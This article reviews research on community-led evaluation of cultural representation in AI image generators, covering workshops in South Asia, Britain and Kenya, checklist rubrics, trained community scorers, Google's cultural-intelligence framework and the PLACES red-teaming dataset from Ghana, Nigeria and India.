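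Scoring each criterion separately would preserve more of the reasons, but the scores would still depend on who gave them. Sri Lankan Tamils also celebrate their new year in April, so a Tamil viewer might have minded the clothes less. Three of the eleven Sri Lankans spoke Tamil, but none came from the Northern or Eastern Province, where much of the Tamil population lives.

### Fixed answers and open questions

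Incorrectness can be judged against a fixed answer, so an evaluator needs little cultural knowledge to check it. The researchers found that the other criteria required progressively more cultural knowledge. A viewer has to know which bodies of water people use for boating to see that the boats were out of place, and what foreigners tend to think of Pakistan to object to the beards.

Some questions require more knowledge but not discussion, though. One well-informed Sikh could probably say whether people go boating at a gurdwara. How much the mistake matters is a more open question. A single criterion can therefore include some points that an evaluator could put on a checklist and others that people would have to discuss.

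Qadri and her co-authors present the matching of criteria to methods as a hypothesis for future work to validate. One test would be to have people score pictures individually, discuss them together and then score them again. If the hypothesis is right, the discussion should hardly change scores for landmarks but should have more effect on scores for connotation.

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used this kind of design to study chatbots. They held eight focus groups with 44 people in the United States, recruited as women, Latino, African American or Southeast Asian. Participants rated the appropriateness of chatbot replies on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. They then discussed each reply with a moderator and rated it again privately, which let anyone who had merely given way in the discussion stick to their original view.

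The published results cover the 38 rules that the researchers drew from the discussions but not how much the ratings changed, so they don't test Qadri's hypothesis. They do show why it is useful to collect reasons along with ratings. In one dialogue, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that they were "no longer considered underprivileged" after five years in the industry and so could not get a scholarship. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could. A developer can turn that comment into a rule against making assumptions about users. It would be hard to derive the same rule from a rating of two out of seven.

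### How discussion changes the task

Discussion sometimes supplies a fact that a participant lacks. In the Pakistani workshop, two people from the mountainous north described how they celebrate the festival of Nauroz. In Skardu, people hold contests in which the person whose egg breaks loses, while the other participant's community gathers for music and sports. A woman from Punjab said she had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. If she had been an annotator working alone, she could only have guessed whether a picture of the festival was any good.

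The argument about women's dress was different, because nobody disputed the facts. The same woman expected a picture of a bazaar to show traditional clothes, not a crop top, "even though that is very me". She thought the pictures should represent the culture rather than a small minority of women. The young man who had complained about the beards replied that all the pictures showed the same culture, and that one of the four could show a woman from "a modern society".

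She wanted a picture to show what is typical, and he wanted a set of pictures to show a range. Both aims are reasonable, and a model could satisfy both by drawing three women in traditional clothes and one in jeans. The two of them reached that solution by changing the question, which they could not have done by filling in a form that asks whether a particular picture is a good representation.

Others in the workshop asked what the pictures were for. One participant wondered whether they wanted AI to "wash away our sins" by removing the electricity poles from Pakistani streets. Another said officials and ambassadors would want flattering images, but "we want to have stray cats" and poles. A tourist board and a documentary maker could reasonably give opposite scores to the same image of a street.

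A participant from Kashmir questioned what counts as diversity. When she asked the model for a Kashmiri woman, it produced women in hijabs. She pointed out that including Muslims makes pictures more diverse in the West, but Muslims are the majority in Kashmir. A diverse set there would include Muslim women without hijabs and women who aren't Muslim. She suspected that the model was applying a Western notion of diversity. The study can't confirm this, since an ordinary stereotype in the training data would produce the same pictures. Her objection holds either way, because an evaluator who counted hijabs as a sign of diversity would give the highest score to a set in which every woman wore one.

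### When people still disagree

Some workshop discussions ended without agreement. When people disagree, an evaluator should first find out what the disagreement is about. If someone lacks a fact, another person may know it. If people have different uses in mind, the evaluator can specify one, or ask about a set of pictures instead of a single one.

If they still disagree, averaging their scores could produce a middling opinion that nobody holds. It is better to report each position, the reasons for it and who held it. Kiden and colleagues recommend publishing evaluators' backgrounds, and two of their small national groups show why. Three South Koreans judged a picture of a person in Incheon. The two 57-year-olds did not object, but the youngest, a member of the research team, found it demeaning because she thought the double eyelids reflected a harmful beauty standard. Of two Nigerian men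 and one Nigerian woman, only the woman found a picture of a Nigerian person demeaning. She was also the only one still living in Nigeria, so it is unclear whether her sex, her residence or something else explains the difference. A majority vote would have recorded both pictures as harmless.

Even with a record of the disagreement, the developer still has to decide what the model will draw, but the record shows whose objection the developer is overruling. When a prompt is ambiguous, the developer can sometimes avoid choosing. Participants in the workshops run by Kiden and colleagues suggested that a generator could offer pictures from several cultural settings and let the user pick.

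Bergman and colleagues didn't require consensus, and they kept a rule even if only one of the two researchers had drawn it from the discussion. This preserved minority concerns, but the resulting rules can conflict, for example when a more harmless reply is less helpful. They suggest going back to the communities to set priorities, deferring to other stakeholders, or both. They also warn that people's preferences are not always ethical and may conflict with human rights. In such cases, they think an evaluator may have to follow experts instead, even though this makes the process less participatory.

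### How far the criteria can be trusted

Of the 37 participants, 30 were under 35 and 31 listed undergraduate or postgraduate education. The man who said one picture looked like "Pakistan from the 70s" was under 25. All the Pakistani participants came from Punjab or Gilgit-Baltistan, so the study included nobody from Sindh, where Karachi is, or from two other provinces. The researchers did not try to represent any country exhaustively, and they do not claim that the same criteria would emerge elsewhere.

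A small group is also a poor check on its own members, because discussion can correct a mistake only if somebody else present knows better. The woman who said that Punjabi women no longer cover their heads was the only Indian participant from Punjab, and the woman who objected to the hijabs was the only Kashmiri. They may well have been right, but nobody else in their workshops was well placed to check. People who talk more also have more influence on the findings. Both attributed quotations that the paper uses to illustrate connotation come from one young Pakistani man, who also made the remark about the 1970s and took one side in the argument about dress.

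Some judgments were difficult to put into words. When asked why a picture was wrong, participants said things like "there's a vibe" or "there's an energy". These reactions may reflect real knowledge, just as a native speaker can hear that a sentence is odd without knowing the rule. But a developer can't act on them, and they might have another cause. In one of the British workshops, a Swiss participant found all the generated pictures "kind of off", then wondered whether she was biased because she knew that AI had made them. An evaluator could check for this bias by mixing in unlabelled real photographs. If people find the photographs equally "off", the feeling is not evidence about the model.

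Qadri and colleagues also leave open how developers should use the findings. They didn't change a model in response to the workshops and then ask participants whether it had improved. A later paper by other researchers, *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), addresses part of this problem with software that learns from a community's ratings and filters out poor pictures. The way to fix a wrong landmark is fairly obvious, but to fix an offensive connotation, developers would need to know which pictures to change, how many of them, and whether the change had offended somebody else.

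### Artists and historians in dialogue

Qadri has also tried a slower method with fewer people. *AI and Non-Western Art Worlds* (2025) describes eight weeks of experiments and conversations among artists, art historians and curators, with the Persian Gulf as a case study. The project uses the sociologist Howard Becker's idea of an "art world", the network of critics, curators, suppliers and audiences who make an artist's work possible. On this view, an evaluation of AI as an artistic tool should involve people besides the artist.

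*Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World* (Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how three artists used whatever generators and data they liked and kept logs of the process. An art historian, an architectural historian and the Iran curator of a major British museum served as commentators. They discussed the artists' plans with them in a workshop beforehand and the results in another afterwards.

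One artist put protest slogans such as "Woman, Life, Freedom" into generated pictures of historical carpets and ceramics. The lettering blended in well but was gibberish. Image generators handled text badly at the time, and an ordinary test would have recorded a spelling failure. But the gibberish reminded the curator of nineteenth-century orientalist paintings, whose artists had put squiggles on carpets. Anyone who read the language could see the mistake, but recognising its connotation required knowledge of the history of painting.

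The commentators and artists also disagreed about whether AI should have more information about Iran. One artist trained three models, one each on Instagram photographs, vintage photographs from an archive of women's lives under the Qajar dynasty, and traditional paintings, and combined them to create a single character. The artist proposed an open library of cultural data that anyone could correct, like Wikipedia. Another artist preferred collections that only certain people could use. The art historian thought "maybe it's OK for Iran to have these secrets". None of the five criteria covers this objection, because they are all based on the assumption that people want a good picture.

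Some of the artists and scholars are co-authors of the 2024 paper, which presumably gave them more control over the conclusions than the South Asian participants had. But only six artists and scholars took part, and the researchers found them through their professional networks. Their discussions can reveal a problem that others have missed, but not how many Iranians would share their concern.

### Whether another team found similar criteria

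The workshops run by Kiden and colleagues are a better check on the five criteria. The team comes from three British universities and works separately from Google, on a project called CulturAI. They planned to build a benchmark from a long list of cultural elements, and presented the list to 34 people in three online workshops in spring 2025. Participants added items such as gait and tribal marks. But those with expertise in cultural studies warned against a universal test, and the team abandoned the benchmark.

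In its place they developed a procedure for small groups from one country. Evaluators write down who they are and what they expect to see, generate several pictures from a fixed prompt, rate each one and then discuss the results. Much of the procedure resembles the five criteria. The written expectations let evaluators notice what is missing. On the rating form, they judge whether a picture reflects real life, whether its elements "make sense together" and whether it has demeaning connotations. Evaluators from Kazakhstan complained that their pictures included Uzbek, Mongolian and Russian features, which is a failure of specificity.

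The match is encouraging, but Kiden and colleagues cite the thick-evaluations paper and adopt some of its language, so it is not fully independent. They also asked evaluators how each picture made them feel, which the five criteria don't measure. The answers didn't closely follow the other ratings. The Irish group laughed about the pictures of Irish families, many of which included alcohol, and gave them fairly positive emotional ratings. But in discussion one woman lamented that "everybody must think the Irish absolutely do nothing but drink".

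The Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but judged none of the pictures demeaning. They explained that the country promotes the same idealised image itself, partly to attract tourists. The Ugandan evaluators judged 60% of the pictures of Uganda demeaning, and feared that the grass-thatched huts shown in the pictures would keep tourists away.

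## Turning community judgments into repeatable measures

Developers of image generators test many versions of a model and want to know quickly whether each one is better than the last. The 2025 workshops were too slow for this, since it took hours of discussion to learn what 37 people thought.

Qadri and colleagues accept that thick evaluation is slow, hard to generalise and at odds with the value computing places on scale, but argue that their findings also show the limits of scale. They cite the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who argued that social worlds are too varied to fit into uniform, scalable units. For example, a test that counted hijabs as a sign of diversity would give wrong results for Kashmir, however many pictures it covered.

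The reply shows that large tests can miss what matters, but not that every repeatable test must. It also doesn't help a developer who has to choose between two versions of a model this week. Qadri (2023) was more practical in *Towards Globally Responsible Generative AI Benchmarks*, presenting her tiers of evaluation partly as a way to meet the "demands of deployment at global scale".

Qadri also helped organise a seminar on culture and generative AI in January 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Over two and a half days, it brought together 28 people from fields including machine learning, anthropology, music and film. *Towards a Multidisciplinary Vision for Culturally Inclusive Generative AI* (Biega, Born and colleagues, 2025) reports that one group planned a project to combine qualitative and quantitative evaluation. The group wanted to use qualitative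 findings to change algorithms without losing the findings' nuance, perhaps by imagining scenarios that anticipate a system's consequences, but it had not yet worked out a method.

### Criteria for canes, drums and boats

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, by Nari Johnson and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, cites the Dagstuhl report and tries to carry out its recommendations. The researchers followed the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, who separate defining a construct from deciding how to measure it. People who have never written software can help with the definition.

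The participants were ten blind and partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, two states in southern India. Researchers from each community chose two objects that mattered there. The UK group discussed a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. The Tamil Nadu group discussed a drum called the mridangam and a board game called pallanguzhi. The Kerala group discussed the white and gold Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam racing boat.

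In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at generated pictures and real photographs, or listened to descriptions of them, and said whether each could represent the object to the general public. They then listed what a good picture must include. Many of their reasons concerned how the object is used. The mridangam, for instance, needs its leather straps because players tune the drum with them. Other reasons concerned objects that could be mistaken for something else, such as a guide cane that looked like a walking stick, which mostly sighted people use.

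Participants also said how they wanted others to see them. The blind participants preferred pictures of braille notetakers with braille keys, which emphasise touch and fit the participants' campaigns for more public spending on accessible technology. A purely factual test would not have revealed this preference, because the devices come with either a standard or a braille keyboard and pictures of both are accurate.

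The researchers turned the comments into 48 yes-or-no criteria, divided into six lists. For example, a guide cane must have white sections and a tip, and must not have candy-cane stripes. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion on its list.

For comparison, the researchers prompted the language model GPT-4o to write lists too. Its list for a braille notetaker required a visual display, which is no use to a blind person, and its list for the mridangam omitted the black disc on the drumhead that gives the drum its tone. Its list for the saree was much closer to the participants' list. Johnson and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could start from a model's draft, ask community members to check it, and hold fuller workshops where the draft is badly wrong.

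### How well a model applied the criteria

The researchers generated 50 pictures of each object with five image models. GPT-4o and a member of the research team then applied the criteria separately. They agreed in 78% to 88% of cases, depending on the object, on whether a picture passed.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because most of the pictures were bad. On five of the six objects, a judge that rejected every picture without looking would have agreed with the researcher at least as often as GPT-4o did.

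| Object | Passed by researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if a judge rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o was good at colour and agreed with the researcher 98% of the time about whether a cane was white. It did badly on shape and material, with 39% agreement on whether the dots formed valid braille and 43% on the shape of the boat's stern. Many of the criteria it handled badly were highly important to participants. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the researchers did not try to optimise its instructions, so a newer model would probably do better.

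The individual criteria are more useful to a developer than an overall verdict, such as a score of two out of five, because they identify specific errors to fix. When the researcher applied them to the mridangam, GPT Image-1 mostly failed because it added decoration to the drum, while the other four image models never drew the black disc.

The finished lists contain only points on which participants broadly agreed, although they disagreed on a third of the workshop pictures. The researchers dropped the question of whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape, for instance. A better judge would not recover what was left out, and the researchers concede that these omissions could reproduce the dominant view within a community. The lists also describe single objects, so they mostly cover the thinner of Qadri's five criteria. They can be used to identify a boat with the wrong stern, but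 not a model that shows only boats when depicting Kerala.

Workshop participants did not check the final measurements either. The researchers compared their own use of the criteria with the majority view in the workshops, and the two matched on over 80% of pictures. But the researchers had derived the criteria from discussions of those same pictures.

### A scorer trained on one person's ratings

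Another Microsoft-led team avoided lists. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* builds on the libraries of 400 photographs that two Kenyan disability organisations and an American one assembled with Thieme and colleagues. Each photograph has a detailed description, and each organisation grouped its photographs under themes it chose, such as education or employment.

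The researchers gave 100 descriptions from each library to three image models, which produced about 300 pictures per community. They screened out offensive pictures, and the organisation's project lead rated the rest from 1 to 5 for how well they represented the community. The researchers then trained Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model that handles images and text, to predict the lead's ratings. The trained model, called a Community Scorer, can rate new pictures without consulting the lead again.

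Leads gave a single overall score because they found the alternatives difficult. When the researchers asked them to compare pictures, they could not consistently say whether making a disabled person look like a child was worse than leaving out the disability. They also struggled to separate representation from image quality. An overall score lets them judge images without categories set by researchers, which Qadri criticises in ordinary annotation, but a developer can't tell from the score what to fix.

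It can also be more forgiving than the yes-or-no checklists, under which one error is enough to reject a picture. The lead for visually impaired Kenyans would give a high rating to a respectful picture of a learner using a digital brailler in an inclusive classroom, even if the device was slightly wrong.

To test the scorers, the researchers generated 90 to 120 new pictures per community from plain prompts such as "A blind person cooking", and the same leads rated them. The researchers measured agreement between the scorers and the leads with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how often two sets of scores put pairs of pictures in the same order. Tau was 0.22 for the Kenyan visual impairment organisation, 0.35 for the Kenyan short-stature organisation and 0.50 for the American one. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.22 means the scorer ordered about 61% of pairs correctly and 0.50 means 75%,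 compared with 50% for guessing.

The strongest existing metric, LLaVAScore, uses a model to rate how well a picture matches its prompt, and it reached 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34. The Community Scorers did better in all three cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The scorers clearly beat an untrained version of Phi-4, so the model learned something from the leads. The test was too small to show whether the scorers improve on a good general metric.

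Some of the scorer's error may come from the ratings. Six months later, the lead for visually impaired Kenyans rated some of the pictures again. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the old and new ratings agreed at 0.54, while the scorer and the lead agreed at 0.24 on the test pictures. In several cases the lead had become stricter after noticing details such as a blindfold or an implausible guide dog. The researchers think the lead's judgment had become more refined. If they are right, the scorer learned from the less careful set of ratings.

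The researchers also simulated a filter that would show users only the pictures a scorer rated 4 or 5. The untrained model let through 95% to 100% of the pictures that leads considered bad. The trained scorers let through 20% to 50% of them and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones. The filter would not be a reliable safeguard against the most offensive pictures, because the researchers had removed those before training.

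### Whether one rater is enough

The researchers deliberately chose a single rater, the lead, whom they treat as having authority to speak for the community, not as one opinion in a sample. One of the Kenyan organisations represents more than 3,000 learners with visual impairments at 250 schools and colleges. Its work on the library began with a workshop for 16 people and continued with visits to urban and rural schools, and it consulted more than 50 members in all.

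A lead who has spent three months settling priorities with other members probably knows more about what the community wants than three strangers whose scores a researcher averages. Each community also has its own scorer, so American preferences don't affect the Kenyan results.

But the method loses disagreement within a community, which Qadri's approach treats as a finding. Members may have argued about the photographs, but the ratings record only the lead's understanding of the outcome. If younger members disliked a picture that the lead rated 5, the scorer would learn to give similar pictures high scores, and a developer using it would not know that those members had disagreed.

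The researchers measured how consistent one lead's ratings were over time, but not how much other members agreed with them. They could check this fairly easily by asking ten other members to rate fifty of the same pictures. If the ratings split clearly by a trait such as age or type of impairment, a developer could report both views or train a scorer for each.

### Google's framework for cultural intelligence

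Google's 2026 framework covers far more cultures and kinds of AI output, but communities have less say over its definitions. Qadri is one of its 19 authors, so it can't be read as her position alone. Google Research lists it on her page as *Measuring Cultural Intelligence of AI Systems*, but the published version has a different title.

Dev and colleagues divide cultural intelligence into three abilities. A model should notice when a question depends on culture, work out which culture is relevant, and then answer well. For example, a model asked whether it is polite to leave food on a plate should recognise that the answer differs between China and Japan. Each ability has its own indicators, so that a poor result points to a particular weakness.

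The researchers drew up the categories of culture themselves, using existing benchmarks, the social science literature and suggestions from a language model. Communities take part later, as raters and as sources of knowledge missing from the web. Developers then decide how much weight to give each indicator. A company launching a model in one country could give less weight to global diversity. This is sensible for product testing, but it lets a developer give little weight to whatever a community cares about most.

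The framework relies on a large repository of cultural knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with an essay Qadri co-wrote for Communications of the ACM five months earlier, which warned against mistaking a dataset for a culture. To guard against that mistake, Dev and colleagues describe any repository as a sample, propose recording where its knowledge came from, and warn that users may trust high scores too much. But a company advertising a high score has little reason to repeat that warning. The framework is still a plan, with no results for any model.

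### Community testing in Ghana, Nigeria and India

In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and several universities started from failures instead of definitions. Qadri is not among them, though they cite her 2023 focus groups. They describe a large red-teaming exercise, in which testers deliberately looked for a system's failures. The testers were students at universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India. The researchers avoided capitals and the largest Indian cities to reach people whom AI safety work usually overlooks.

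After workshops on AI safety, the students wrote prompts over 12 weeks, flagged pictures they considered harmful and explained why. University staff checked the submissions. The dataset contains 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures from at least 524 people.

Erasure was the most common complaint in the students' written comments, as it might have been in the South Asian focus groups. One image showed the goddess Saraswati with a guitar instead of a veena, the stringed instrument she traditionally plays. A request for a surgeon from the Ewe, a Ghanaian ethnic group, produced an image of a white man operating on a sheep.

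Other complaints concerned norms that standard safety categories don't include. Students in Ghana objected to Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, which is taboo, and to a man waving with his left hand. A student in Karnataka objected to a monitor lizard inside a house, because people there consider it a very bad omen.

The researchers found these harms in comments that students added after choosing "other" on the submission form. Only about 15% of the pairs have such comments, and the Nigerian students wrote so few that the researchers left them out of this analysis. A language model grouped the comments before two researchers interpreted them. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have missed non-Western themes, which weakens a search for non-Western harms.

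About 58% of the locally recruited students' prompts mentioned something culturally specific, compared with 74% in Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online challenge whose participants came mostly from North America. But the students' prompts covered a wider range of cultural topics, with more about food, places, rituals and social life and relatively less about art.

The dataset does not show how often generators fail, because the students were trying to make them fail. Measuring the failure rate would require counting failures on fixed prompts, as in ViSAGe. The study also leaves open what a generator should do about an omen or a taboo. A Ga viewer may dislike a picture of fishing on a Tuesday, but a journalist writing about the taboo might need one.

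The work could also be distressing. The project paid for a counsellor in Punjab, and about 39% of the students there used the service.

### Who decides

The four projects divide the decisions differently.

| Project | Who defines the criteria | Who judges | Who controls the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community-informed rubrics | Researchers, from points participants agreed on | GPT-4o, checked against a researcher | Researchers |
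| Community Scorers | Each organisation, through its photograph library | One lead, then a model trained on the lead's ratings | Organisations control access to their libraries; researchers train the scorers and release the ratings |
| Cultural-intelligence framework | Researchers, with developers choosing the weights | Reference data, human raters or AI judges | Mainly the developer running the test |
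| PLACES | Researchers set the form; students can describe other harms | Students, with university staff checking | Researchers publish the prompts and decide who can see the pictures |

Only the disability organisations have lasting control over something they made. Their contracts required them to release their libraries, but each organisation sets the licence and the conditions of access. This partly answers the worry about companies extracting knowledge from communities.

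The workshops on canes and boats are more open to that objection. Johnson and colleagues describe them as consultation, since the participants attended once and did not own the results. Participants received £75 in the UK and 500 rupees, about £5, in India.

PLACES has "participatory" in its title, and the universities could adapt recruitment and pay to local conditions. But the researchers designed the form and analysed the answers, so the project was in most respects community-centred rather than participatory. None of the four projects gives community members the power to stop a company from releasing a model that does badly.

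### Effects on released products

None of these papers reports that a company changed a released product because of what communities said. The closest example is the filter for disability images, which the researchers only simulated. Johnson and colleagues warn that participants may see no improvement in the models people use, and urge evaluators to be honest with participants about this.

Companies seldom explain in detail why a new model depicts people differently, so Google or Microsoft may have used some of these findings without saying so. A developer could test the effect of community ratings by adjusting a generator with one community's ratings, then asking members of that community to rate a mix of pictures from the old and new versions without knowing which version made each. The three disability organisations would be a good place to start, since their leads have already rated hundreds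 of pictures from existing models.
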